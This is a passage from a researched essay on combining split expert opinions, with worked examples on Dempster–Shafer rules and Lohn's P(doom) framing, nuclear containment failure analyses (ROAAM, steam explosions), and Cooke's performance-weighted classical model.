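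Intervals also have weaknesses. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to volunteer. Naming an event may also lead people to think it possible. Kriegler and colleagues address this second problem by focusing on the lower end of each interval, because an expert with doubts can always set it to zero. But nine participants gave no probabilities at all, and four of the 22 who responded about the Atlantic circulation thought that asking for probabilities was inappropriate. An interval of 0 to 1 would have represented that view fairly, and it would have widened the combined results.

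Even a range can leave out dissenting experts. When Kriegler and colleagues compare their results with the earlier interviews, they report a probability of 0.05 to 0.95 for an Atlantic shutdown under high warming "from those experts who considered a shutdown possible". That range excludes the three experts who thought a shutdown was impossible.

### Belief and plausibility

Another approach separates the evidence for an event from the evidence against it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this approach for the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. The probability of such a catastrophe is popularly called "P(doom)". Lohn argues that a single probability suits this question poorly because the uncertainty is mostly epistemic.

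In his introductory example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. *Belief* in a star is the share that the evidence definitely supports, which is 1/6 because one side is known to have a star. *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against a star, which is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. If asked for a probability, someone might say 1/3, because one of the three sides seen has a star.

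An expert's opinion then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An analyst can also allow for an unreliable expert. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the result is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The remaining 0.2 is ignorance, not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person.

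Lohn uses this to reinterpret a disagreement from a structured debate on AI, in which "concerned" participants put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and "sceptics" put it at 0.001. He calculates probability as the evidence for extinction divided by the total evidence for and against it. The concerned group's estimate could then come from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would see the same small amount of evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it.

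This is arithmetically possible, but it is unlikely to be what the two groups meant. It requires concerned participants to answer 0.25 while believing they know almost nothing, because Lohn's formula does not account for the size of the ignorance. If the analyst split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the concerned group's probability would be about 0.5. Lohn himself thinks the groups' stated reasons point to different beliefs about the case for catastrophe. He also says an analyst cannot know which triplet an expert has in mind without asking.

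He proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These questions would help with any split panel. Suppose two scientists both write 0, one because nobody has shown that a failure is possible and the other because the physics forbids it. Their probabilities alone would not distinguish them, but the first would report little evidence either way and the second would report strong evidence against a failure.

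### Dempster's and Yager's rules on a split panel

Lohn demonstrates two rules for combining independent experts' estimates. Both start by multiplying every part of one expert's triplet by every part of the other's. A product counts as support for the event if one part is certainty that it will happen and the other is either the same certainty or ignorance. The same applies to support against the event. The product of two ignorance parts is ignorance, and the product of certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it will not is *conflict*. The rules differ only in how they treat conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest to add up to 1, while Yager's rule adds it to the ignorance.

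In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the products are 0.03 for, 0.68 against and 0.29 in conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.32. But if the remainder represents ignorance, nothing conflicts, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. Misreading what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80% can therefore change the belief tenfold.

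Suppose one expert gives the event a probability of 0.99, another gives it 0.01, and neither admits any ignorance. The support for the event is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, the support against it is the same, and the other 0.9802 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict, which is 98% of the total, and rescales the two equal supports to 0.5 each. Yager's rule gives a belief of about 0.01 and a plausibility of about 0.99. The table compares this pair with three others.

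| The two experts | Dempster: belief and plausibility | Yager: belief and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01, no ignorance | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, no ignorance | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 1 and 0, no ignorance | Undefined | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 0, each 30% reliable | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0.21 and 0.79 |

If the experts assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule cannot distinguish a split from agreement on 0.5, so it has the same fault as an average. When the experts say exactly 1 and 0, the conflict is total and the rule divides zero by zero. Yager's rule does distinguish the cases, and treats total conflict as total ignorance. But it handles the second row badly. If two experts both know that a coin is fair, they agree, yet the rule treats half of their combined opinion as conflict. Allowing for unreliable experts brings the two rules' results close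 together, because there is then much less conflict.

Panels usually have more than two members, and Yager's rule can then give different results depending on the order in which the analyst combines their opinions. Suppose two experts say 0.99 and a third says 0.01. If the analyst combines the two who agree and then adds the third, belief in the event is 0.01. If the analyst starts with one from each side and adds the other high expert last, belief is 0.98, because the earlier conflict has been converted to ignorance, which doesn't count against the last expert's opinion. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying all the opinions together before assigning the conflict to ignorance. But then one dissenter at 0.01 against five experts at 0.99 also leaves a belief of about 0.01, which seems far too much influence for one person.

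Dempster's rule has a more famous problem when there are three or more possible outcomes. In a counterexample by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. The rule multiplies their probabilities for a tumour to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, discards the conflicting combinations, and rescales what is left to 100%. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

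The rule gives this result because each doctor assigns zero probability to the other's diagnosis. If each has really ruled out the other's diagnosis, only a tumour remains. But few doctors who leave out a diagnosis mean that it is impossible. If each gives the other's diagnosis 0.001 and lowers their own to 0.989, the tumour's probability falls from 1 to about 0.05. A result that changes this much when a zero becomes 0.001 is a poor basis for treating a patient, and estimates from split panels contain many zeros.

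Lohn acknowledges most of these difficulties. He cites Zadeh on paradoxical outcomes, says that no rule is always best, and calls the strange and varied results that different rules can give an important shortcoming. When experts conflict, belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. Experts might also estimate them less accurately than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. However, he thinks it may sometimes be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. He mainly aims to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

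His requirement that the experts be independent is probably the most serious limitation for a split panel, because its members have often read the same documents. For such experts, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling of the triplets. If one expert answers 0.99, another answers 0.01, and neither reports any ignorance, the pooled estimate is 0.5. The two extra questions are therefore more useful than the rules for combining the answers, and each expert's answers are worth publishing separately.

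### What it is worth to find out who is right

The clearest example of the harm in hiding a split between experts is the company that can pay 20 to prevent a loss of 100. Suppose an analyst tells the company only that the probability of the loss is 0.5. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, so the company should pay the 20.

If the 0.5 comes from averaging two models, one that puts the probability of the loss at 1 and another that puts it at 0, the company could try to find out which is right. Half the time it would learn that the loss is coming and pay 20, and half the time it would learn that there is no danger and pay nothing, so its expected cost would fall from 20 to 10. The answer is therefore worth up to 10, which decision analysts call the value of information. If the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the value would be 9.5. If the 0.5 is instead irreducible chance, as with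 a coin that hasn't been tossed yet, research can't improve the estimate and the company should spend nothing on it.

Research on a split helps only if it could change the decision, and a real test is rarely conclusive. Suppose the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever model is correct. After a reassuring result, the chance of the loss is still 0.1, so doing nothing costs 10 on average. The expected cost with the test is 15, down from 20 without it, so the test is worth 5. If the test is right only 80% of the time, the chance of the loss after a reassuring result is 0.2. Paying and not paying then cost the same on average, so the test is worth nothing.

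Zickfeld and colleagues had each expert design a 15-year research programme costing $500 million a year, then asked whether it would narrow their uncertainty about the Atlantic circulation in 2100. Ten of the 12 gave at least a 60% chance that it would, and the other two gave at least an 80% chance that it wouldn't. Half the panel believed that the circulation was in principle quite predictable, while the other half believed that even full knowledge would leave a broad range. So the experts disagreed about how much of their uncertainty was epistemic, and an average of their collapse probabilities could not have shown that.

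Nine of the 12 thought that a warning system was feasible after such a programme, but most of them doubted that it could give 20 years' notice. A company or government that has to decide before the programme's results arrive also cannot use them for that decision.

The value of a test depends on the weight given to each model, but people can agree to run the test without agreeing on the weights. If w is the weight the company gives the model that predicts the loss, a conclusive test is worth 80w when w is below 0.2 and 20(1 − w) when it is above. A test that costs 5 is therefore worth running for any weight between about 0.06 and 0.75, and people whose weights fall anywhere in that range can agree to run it.

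## Resolving a split by breaking the physics into parts

Researchers could not melt a full-sized reactor core to test whether the debris would break through a Mark I containment shell. Instead, after 1990, Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleagues divided the question, on which six experts had disagreed, into narrower ones that other researchers could calculate, measure or dispute separately. He had already used a similar approach on steam explosions, which can also cause a containment to fail, and the argument over that study is the best evidence of what the approach can and cannot do.

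### A chain in place of one question

*The Probability of Liner Failure in a Mark-I Containment, Part I* (Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila, 1993) follows the molten debris from the reactor vessel to the steel shell, or liner. The analysis has to establish how the debris leaves the vessel, how it spreads over the floor, how it reacts with the concrete (which affects how hot it is when it reaches the shell), and what it does to the steel.

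Theofanous and his colleagues named the approach the risk-oriented accident analysis methodology, or ROAAM. Physical models connect each step to the next. When the physics leaves a quantity uncertain, the analysts judge how likely each value is, and a probability calculation carries that uncertainty through to the end of the chain. If two accounts of a process are too different to combine, the analysts can treat them as separate scenarios, but each scenario must be physically consistent from start to finish.

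An invented example shows how judgments and calculations combine. Suppose the analysts give a 0.1 chance to a large release of melt, and a 0.1 chance that a large release is still well above its melting point when it reaches the shell. A spreading calculation shows that only a large release piles up deep enough to matter, and a heat calculation shows that the steel fails only if the debris is both deep and very hot. The probability of failure is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A critic who puts the second chance at 0.5 gets 0.05 instead. A critic who is certain of failure has to argue that both chances are 1 or find a mistake in the calculations.

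The 1990 panel gave probabilities for the whole process at once, so a 0 or a 1 did not show which step an expert had in mind. When the process is split into a chain of steps, water on the floor changes particular ones, and the experts can argue about how much heat it removes.

The judged probabilities are deliberately crude. In the earlier steam explosion study, Theofanous and his colleagues defined a few levels of likelihood in words and gave each a power of ten, to avoid suggesting more precision than such judgements can have. For example, they assigned 1 in 1,000 to behaviour they considered "physically unreasonable".

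### Comments and replies in the same volume

ROAAM also made the analysts, rather than the outside experts, responsible for supplying the numbers. *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure* (1991), a conference paper on the method, explains that the analysts assembled the earlier research on the shell and asked for comments from most of the people whose work they had used. The NRC then published the analysis, the comments and the analysts' replies together as NUREG/CR-5423, so the analysts had to defend their numbers in print.

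This has a clear advantage over a poll because a reader can see whether an objection was answered. But it also concentrates power in the analysts, who choose the steps, the models and the first set of probabilities, and write the last reply in each exchange. The analysts were also not independent of the regulator, since Santa Barbara and the NRC produced the 1993 paper jointly.

Under the method, analysts address this concern by inviting others to redo parts of the work, and the NRC sponsored a follow-up that did so. *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner* (NUREG/CR-6025, 1993) added independent evaluations from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories, and the company ANATECH. It concluded that the results converged enough "to recognize that the issue has been resolved".

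This kind of convergence is better evidence than agreement reached in a meeting, because each group had to do its own technical work. But the four groups evaluated different parts of the problem, so they did not produce four independent answers to the whole question. If the framework had left out an important route to failure, all four could have done their parts correctly without noticing the omission.

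Water also mattered for a practical decision, because the NRC's staff was considering whether to connect the drywell sprays to a water supply that didn't depend on the plant's normal or emergency AC power. According to the NRC, the water could cool the steel shell enough to delay or prevent its failure. It could also cool the debris or, failing that, trap some of the radioactive particles coming off it. So even someone who doubted that water would save the shell could see a reason to install the connection.

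### Steam explosions and a range from 0 to 1

A steam explosion can happen when a molten core pours into the water left at the bottom of the reactor vessel and releases its heat in about a thousandth of a second. The explosion might drive a slug of material upwards, tear off the top of the vessel and throw it through the containment. Engineers call this alpha-mode failure.

Specialists had disagreed for years about the probability of such a failure after a core melt. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 government assessment, put it between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, with a median of 1 in 100. A 1982 British report concluded that there was no reason to narrow that range. A Swedish government committee thought such a failure could be ruled out completely, and Theofanous and a colleague judged the probability to be at least 100 times lower than the 1975 median.

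In August 1984 the NRC's staff asked that its licensing boards be told about a new study that made the disagreement look even worse. *Board Notification* (Speis, 1984) describes how Marshall Berman of Sandia and two colleagues modelled the process from the pouring of the melt to the flight of the vessel head. They divided the plausible range of each uncertain input into thirds, drew values uniformly at random from one third at a time, and counted how often the containment failed.

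| Values drawn from | Probability that the containment fails, given a core melt |
|---|---|
| The lower third of every range | 0 |
| The middle third of every range | About 0.0001 |
| The upper third of every range | Nearly 1 |
| The whole of every range | 0.046 |

Berman and his colleagues warned that the middle figure "should not be used as a best estimate". The table's last row, from a separate run, shows why. Drawing inputs from the whole range gives a probability about 460 times higher than drawing them from the middle third, although both treat the inputs evenly. Containment fails only above a threshold, and inputs from the middle third almost never combine to exceed it, because they exclude the large pours and efficient explosions that cause most of the damage.

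The 0.046 isn't a best estimate either, since it comes from treating every value in each range as equally likely, and nobody had grounds for that. Speis noted that even the span from 0 to 1 depended on the distributions chosen. The more useful result was that the inputs that mattered most were the diameter of the pour, which affects how much melt mixes with the water, and the share of the heat that becomes mechanical energy. A laboratory could at least try to measure both.

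### The published exchange

Theofanous, Najafi and Rumble (1987), in *An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure. Part I*, used a chain of physical steps to reach the much more reassuring conclusion that steam explosions posed no significant threat to the containment. They considered only a core melt at low pressure in a pressurised water reactor, with a single explosion. The Steam Explosion Review Group, an NRC committee of specialists, reviewed the work over three meetings, and the NRC's version included the reviewers' comments and the replies.

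Berman was not persuaded and listed 20 concerns in *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure"* (1988). Theofanous answered them in the same journal, at times with obvious irritation, in *Response to "Comments on 'An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure'"* (1988). He suggested that Berman carefully reread the first part of the study.

One argument between Berman and Theofanous was about what the 1987 study's final number meant. The study was about a large hypothetical population of core melts, an unknown fraction of which would break the containment. It gave a probability of 0.00013 that this fraction was above 1 in 10,000. Berman noticed that the study's graph had no points between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, so almost all of that probability belonged to fractions above 1 in 10. He said the study had understated the danger by a factor of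 1,000. Theofanous replied that the gap came from the number of points in the calculation, and that a newer program gave a smoother curve.

Berman's correction matters less than it seems to, because the average chance that a core melt breaks the containment is below about 0.00023 on either reading, if the study's inputs are right. Even if all of the 0.00013 belonged to a fraction of exactly 1, it would add only 0.00013 to that average. The remaining cases, with fractions of 1 in 10,000 or less, could add at most 0.0001.

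Berman's criticism of the inputs was much stronger, because small errors in them could greatly change the answer. He calculated from the study's own graph that raising the energy of the flying vessel head by about 7% would raise the frequency of containment failure from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. Raising it by 46% would make failure certain. Theofanous and his colleagues knew about this sensitivity and said they had dealt with it by choosing cautious inputs throughout. Berman disputed this.

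The most important input was the mass of melt that mixes with water before the explosion. The two sides' estimates of this mass depended on the size of the hole the melt pours through.

| Area of the hole | Theofanous and colleagues | Berman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square metre | 3.7 to 7.4 | 21 to 31.5 |
| 5.5 square metres | 8.7 to 17.5 | 68.3 to 126 |

Theofanous later estimated that the containment would be in danger only if somewhat more than 25 tonnes of melt mixed with the water. His own range stays below that figure even for the larger hole, while Berman's reaches it with the smaller one. Neither man changed his mind, but this was real progress, because the range from 0 to 1 had largely become a disagreement about whether 25 tonnes of melt could mix with water in time.

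Berman and Theofanous disagreed about how the melt would mix with water. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, inspectors found that about 20 tonnes of core material had reached the bottom of the vessel while the perforated plates above it were largely undamaged, so the melt had probably come through in many small streams. Theofanous had devised a rule that the outer 10 centimetres of a single large jet mixes with water. Berman applied it to the small streams, which would then mix entirely. Theofanous answered that Berman had misapplied the rule, because many streams together would produce so much steam that little water would remain between them.

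Neither had the measurements to prove his case. Theofanous conceded that suitable data did not exist, but said that his second model, which treated steam and water separately, predicted slightly less mixing than the first. Agreement between two models from the same group shows that the result doesn't depend on one simplification, but the assumptions they share could still be wrong.

B. W. Marshall of Sandia suggested testing the calculation against experiments in which hot melt poured into water. Theofanous replied that these had recorded only the outer width of the mixture, whereas the calculation predicted how much melt and water the mixture contained. The objection is fair, and it shows an advantage of the chain, which at least made clear what an experiment needed to measure.

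### Objections to the method

M. L. Corradini of the University of Wisconsin, vice-chairman of the review group, wrote a more sympathetic letter. He thought the study had made significant technical advances but worried that readers would mistake its probability, "a quantitative opinion", for a technical fact. He pointed out that if engineers fully understood the explosion and knew the starting conditions, the true value would be close to either 0 or 1. Theofanous did not object to the extra emphasis on subjectivity and said the judgements would improve as independent investigators contributed to different parts of the problem.

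Corradini also wrote that none of the review group's members, who had concentrated on the explosion, had been capable of critically assessing the structural analysis. This was a weakness in the review because the study's result depended heavily on a structural assumption. The study assumed that a powerful explosion would break the bottom of the vessel first, using up much of the energy that might otherwise throw the top. It reported that without this effect, the probability of failure was about 100 times higher.

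Other researchers had calculated that a break at the bottom would cut the upward energy by a factor of about 2 or 3, compared with 6 to 11 in the 1987 study. Berman argued that the study's two-dimensional model made the whole bottom come away at once, while a real vessel would more likely tear in one place and lose less energy. Theofanous answered that the geometry of the vessel justified the symmetry, and that Berman could do a three-dimensional calculation if he thought one necessary. He also insisted that the run without the break was only for perspective and not part of the probability estimate. Leaving that run out of the estimate is reasonable if a break at the bottom is practically certain, but Berman doubted that it was.

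Multiplying rounded probabilities creates another difficulty. Berman complained that allowing only powers of ten could understate the uncertainty and make the product too small. If an expert believes each of four necessary steps has a probability of 0.3, rounding to the nearest power of ten turns each into 0.1, and the product falls from 0.0081 to 0.0001, a factor of about 80. Theofanous replied that he had intended all the inputs to err on the side of caution. Rounding every step up would avoid the problem but produce a higher final figure.

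The multiplication is also valid only if the accident has to pass through every step. Berman (1986), in *Evaluation of the bases for estimating alpha-mode failure probabilities*, observed that most analyses of steam explosions assume this. If four steps each have a probability of 0.1, but a second route needs only two of them, the probability is about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Publishing the analysis lets critics point out a missing route, but only if someone thinks of it.

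Berman also feared unexpected interactions, in which a cautious assumption about one step makes a later step look safer than it is. Theofanous saw no such possibility and asked him to be specific. That demand is reasonable in an argument about a particular calculation, but less reasonable when the question is how confident to be, since the analyst is also supposed to allow for mistakes that nobody has identified. Theofanous called the possibility of such mistakes "intangible uncertainty", accepted that it was impossible to quantify, and expected it to shrink as more people worked on the problem. A final figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore includes no explicit allowance for the chance that the framework itself is wrong.

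Theofanous and Berman also disagreed about who could change the inputs. Theofanous had invited the reviewers to submit their own distributions, with justification, and had offered to run them. Berman asked for several runs with larger masses of melt but did not get them, and Theofanous said that Berman had given no good basis for considering such masses plausible. A framework is much less open to rival estimates if its author decides which ones to run.

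### What it meant to call the issue resolved

The NRC convened a second review group in 1995. Nine of its eleven experts concluded that alpha-mode failure was "resolved from a risk perspective", according to *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure*. They meant that its probability was very low, that it added little or nothing to a plant's overall risk, and that further research was unlikely to change the probability much. An issue can be resolved in this sense even if much of the physics is still not understood. The same experts recommended more experiments and analysis on other interactions between melt and water, including milder ones.

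The standard for calling an issue resolved varied. Direct containment heating occurs when debris sprayed out at high pressure heats the air in the containment. *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (Pilch, Allen and Klamerus, 1996) counted this issue as resolved if the conditional probability of containment failure was below 0.1, which is a hundred times the level that Theofanous had called physically unreasonable. The follow-up on the Mark I shell cited convergence between evaluations instead. The word "resolved" alone therefore doesn't show which standard an issue has met.

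Narrowing the question explains the reassuring conclusion of 1987 much better than new experiments do, since both sides agreed a year later that the crucial measurements were missing. The 1987 study set aside high pressures and repeated explosions, and its framework reduced much of the dispute to the mass of melt that could mix with water and the energy lost through the bottom of the vessel. Later research may have helped to persuade the second group, but that group also had the easier task of deciding whether the remaining uncertainty mattered to a plant's total risk, which did not require knowing exactly how melt and water mix.

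Changing who judged, and by what rule, also affected the result. If the nine had given a probability of 0 and the two dissenters 1, the equal-weight averaging used in the 1990 reactor study would have produced 0.18, which no regulator would call negligible. The dissenters may have meant only that the question was still open. Even so, polling experts was an odd way to confirm a method designed to replace polling, and Berman had warned in 1988 that "no popularity poll will suffice" to settle the issue.

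He also worried about people treating the question as settled. He said that review panels were already citing the 1987 study as a reason to give further research low priority, and that this had cut short the experiments needed to check it. Theofanous replied that a pure scientist can remain agnostic forever, but an engineer has to recognise when there is enough evidence to decide, because delay has its own risks.

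A decision was pending on whether operators of pressurised water reactors should lower the pressure in the cooling system during a severe accident. Theofanous wanted them to, partly to prevent direct containment heating, and West Germany had already ordered the change. Berman pointed to Sandia's tests with 20 kilograms of melt, in which 32 of 37 exploded spontaneously at atmospheric pressure, compared with none of five at more than five times that pressure. Lowering the pressure might therefore prevent direct containment heating but make an explosion more likely.

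The tests are good evidence that pressure affects whether an explosion starts. But five tests without an explosion are too few to show that explosions at high pressure are rare, because a true rate of 45% would produce the same result about one time in 20. The tests also could not show whether an explosion in a reactor would be large enough to break the containment. An operator still had to judge that from the disputed estimate of how much melt would mix with the water.

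## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests how well each expert estimates. Averaging, facilitated discussion and chains of physical steps don't test this. The analyst asks every expert seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. Cooke called it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing.

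### From seed questions to weights

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the procedure. A typical panel answers about ten seed questions about measurable quantities from the experts' own field. Each expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every quantity, and answers the target questions in the same form.

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The true answers of a well-calibrated expert should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions. If N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ the probability of interval i, and sᵢ the share of true answers that landed in it, the analyst calculates

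D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

D is 0 when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the p-value of this test, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

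An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be of any use, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, with a small margin at each end. The score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution compared with one spread evenly over that range:

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

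where rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i takes up. The analyst averages this over the questions. The true answers play almost no part in it, so anyone can get a high information score by being rash.

An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. Everyone else's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and the analyst combines the distributions in a linear pool. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of the two scores. Cooke proved that, over a large number of questions, experts maximise their expected weight under this rule by stating what they believe.

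In practice, experts' weights depend far more on calibration than on information, because calibration scores within one panel often differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

### Two engineers who disagree

Suppose two engineers answer ten seed questions on a scale of 0 to 100, and the true answers are 10, 25, 40, 46, 48, 52, 54, 60, 75 and 90. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each engineer gives the same three quantiles for every question.

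| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 98% | 2% |

B's answers are almost eight times as informative as A's, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when about one should have.

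The engineers then estimate the pressure at which a vessel will burst. A's quantiles are 30, 50 and 70 atmospheres, and B's are 8, 10 and 12. If the operator runs the vessel at 20 atmospheres, A's distribution gives a 3% chance that it will burst and B's gives 95%. Equal weights give 49%. The classical model gives 5%, or 3% if the cut-off removes B.

Small changes in the seed questions can reverse this result. If the true answers of 40, 60 and 75 had been 47, 53 and 54, A's scores would be the same, but B would have missed only three times. B's calibration score would rise to 0.31, B's weight to 75%, and the estimated chance of a burst to 0.72, even though the experts' own estimates for the vessel would be unchanged.

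### The record on past panels

Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem shows performance weights beat equal weights, so the argument for them depends on experience. Their 2008 database covers 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects including reactor accidents, volcanoes, dikes, food poisoning and option prices. They scored each combination by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights were strictly best in 27 panels. In another 15, performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights came first in one panel, and a single expert beat both combinations in the remaining two.

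These figures make the method look better than it is, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise on larger samples and found a significant advantage with 28 panels but none with 40.

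Colson and Cooke (2017) reply in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads, another gives it 0.2, and half of the tosses so far have been heads. The two experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times better than the second. The combined probability of tails then falls to 0.32, and the analyst tests this figure on the removed tail. Over ten tosses, the bias makes the combination look about 100 times worse than it is.

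The reply is correct about the bias. It also shows how unstable the weights can be, since a single toss moved one expert's weight from 50% to 80%.

A fairer test holds back several questions. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 for every way of dividing the seed questions. Colson and Cooke studied later panels and preferred to set the weights on 80% of the questions and test them on the other 20%. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended that collection to 49 panels.

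| Study | Panels | Panels in which performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 |

The last two rows overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Even so, if the two kinds of weighting were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins in 49 would be about 2 in 10 million.

On the questions held back, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They still scored higher on the product of calibration and informativeness because their distributions were much narrower. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither calibration score is bad, but a regulator who mainly fears being surprised may reasonably prefer the wider distributions that equal weights give. Performance weights also improved best guesses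 only modestly. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool, so most of the gain came from pooling whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

The tests have other limits. A study with ten seed questions has only two left for testing. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports weighting by performance in general but doesn't validate the weights in any particular study. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both later evaluations, although the data are public and Eggstaff's team reached a similar result.

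Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ in skill or whether the differences in their scores were luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck might be a sufficient explanation in about a fifth of the panels. This is good evidence that some experts are persistently better than others, at least within one set of seed questions. Calibration was generally poor, and about three quarters of the 530 experts would fail a test of it at the 5% level.

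### What the weights do to a split panel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no seed questions for its panel on the Mark I shell. In case A12, where the panel split evenly between 0 and 1, performance weights could have produced any figure from 0 to 1. If one expert had received all the weight, as happened in a third of the Delft panels, the result would have been either 0 or 1.

This might improve on equal weights, because a test of skill is a better reason to favour one camp than the number of its members who were invited. But the result now depends on the choice of seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every set of 13. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. On a panel like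 the one in case A12, swings of that size could move the combined estimate from certain failure to certain safety.

Clients sometimes ask how an analyst can give an expert no weight. Cooke and Goossens suggest answering that the other experts have already contributed what that expert knows. This is often true when opinions overlap, but it is false when the method removes a whole camp, because none of the remaining experts holds that camp's view.

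Cooke and Goossens recommend recalculating the result leaving out one seed question at a time, and then one expert at a time. For a split panel, the analyst should add up each camp's weight in every recalculation. If one camp keeps most of the weight throughout, that is evidence in its favour. If most of the weight shifts from one camp to the other, the seed questions have not established which camp to favour, and a single weighted figure would hide this. The analyst should also report the calibration scores, since the weights are only relative. On one panel, about how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every combination scored about 0.0001, and the formula still produced weights.

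### Whether the seed questions test the right skill

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. Analysts can rarely check this, because they ask experts when they can't soon observe the answer themselves.

A Dutch study of property investment was an exception. The seed questions were about office rents in large cities, and the targets were the rents of particular buildings, which became known a year later. The performance-weighted combination gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. On the seed questions alone, its calibration score was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for equal weights. With the targets included, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. But the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values, so which combination was better depends on whether the client wanted good calibration or accurate medians.

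A study of space debris went less well. To weight experts' forecasts for the next ten years, the study tested them on how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular past years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens consider these questions a bad choice. It is hard to say whether an analyst could have known that beforehand.

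Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank types of seed questions. The best are predictions in the same subject as the target, for which data will arrive soon after the interviews. Past results that the experts have not seen are acceptable, as are predictions in a neighbouring subject. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort, but they are often the only option for new problems. For example, when a parasite infected a species of oyster for the first time, the analysts had to ask about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

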